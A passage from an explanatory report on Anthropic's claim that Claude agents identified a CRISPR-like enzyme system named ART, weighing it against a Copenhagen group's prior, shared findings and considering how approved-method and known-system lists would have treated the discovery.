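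The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Anthropic named the system ART. Its function is unknown and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results, so its value cannot yet be estimated.

Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

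An expert at the University of Copenhagen later said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The match does not prove that the agents used the group's findings, because anyone studying the DNA could notice the repeats. But even if the agents worked independently, their finding was new only to people outside the Copenhagen group.

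A list of approved methods would have allowed the search, since by Anthropic's own account scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. It is harder to reconstruct what a list of known enzyme systems would have contained. If the Copenhagen group had not published its findings, those findings would fail the date check, and the list would have excluded ART unless the group had written it.
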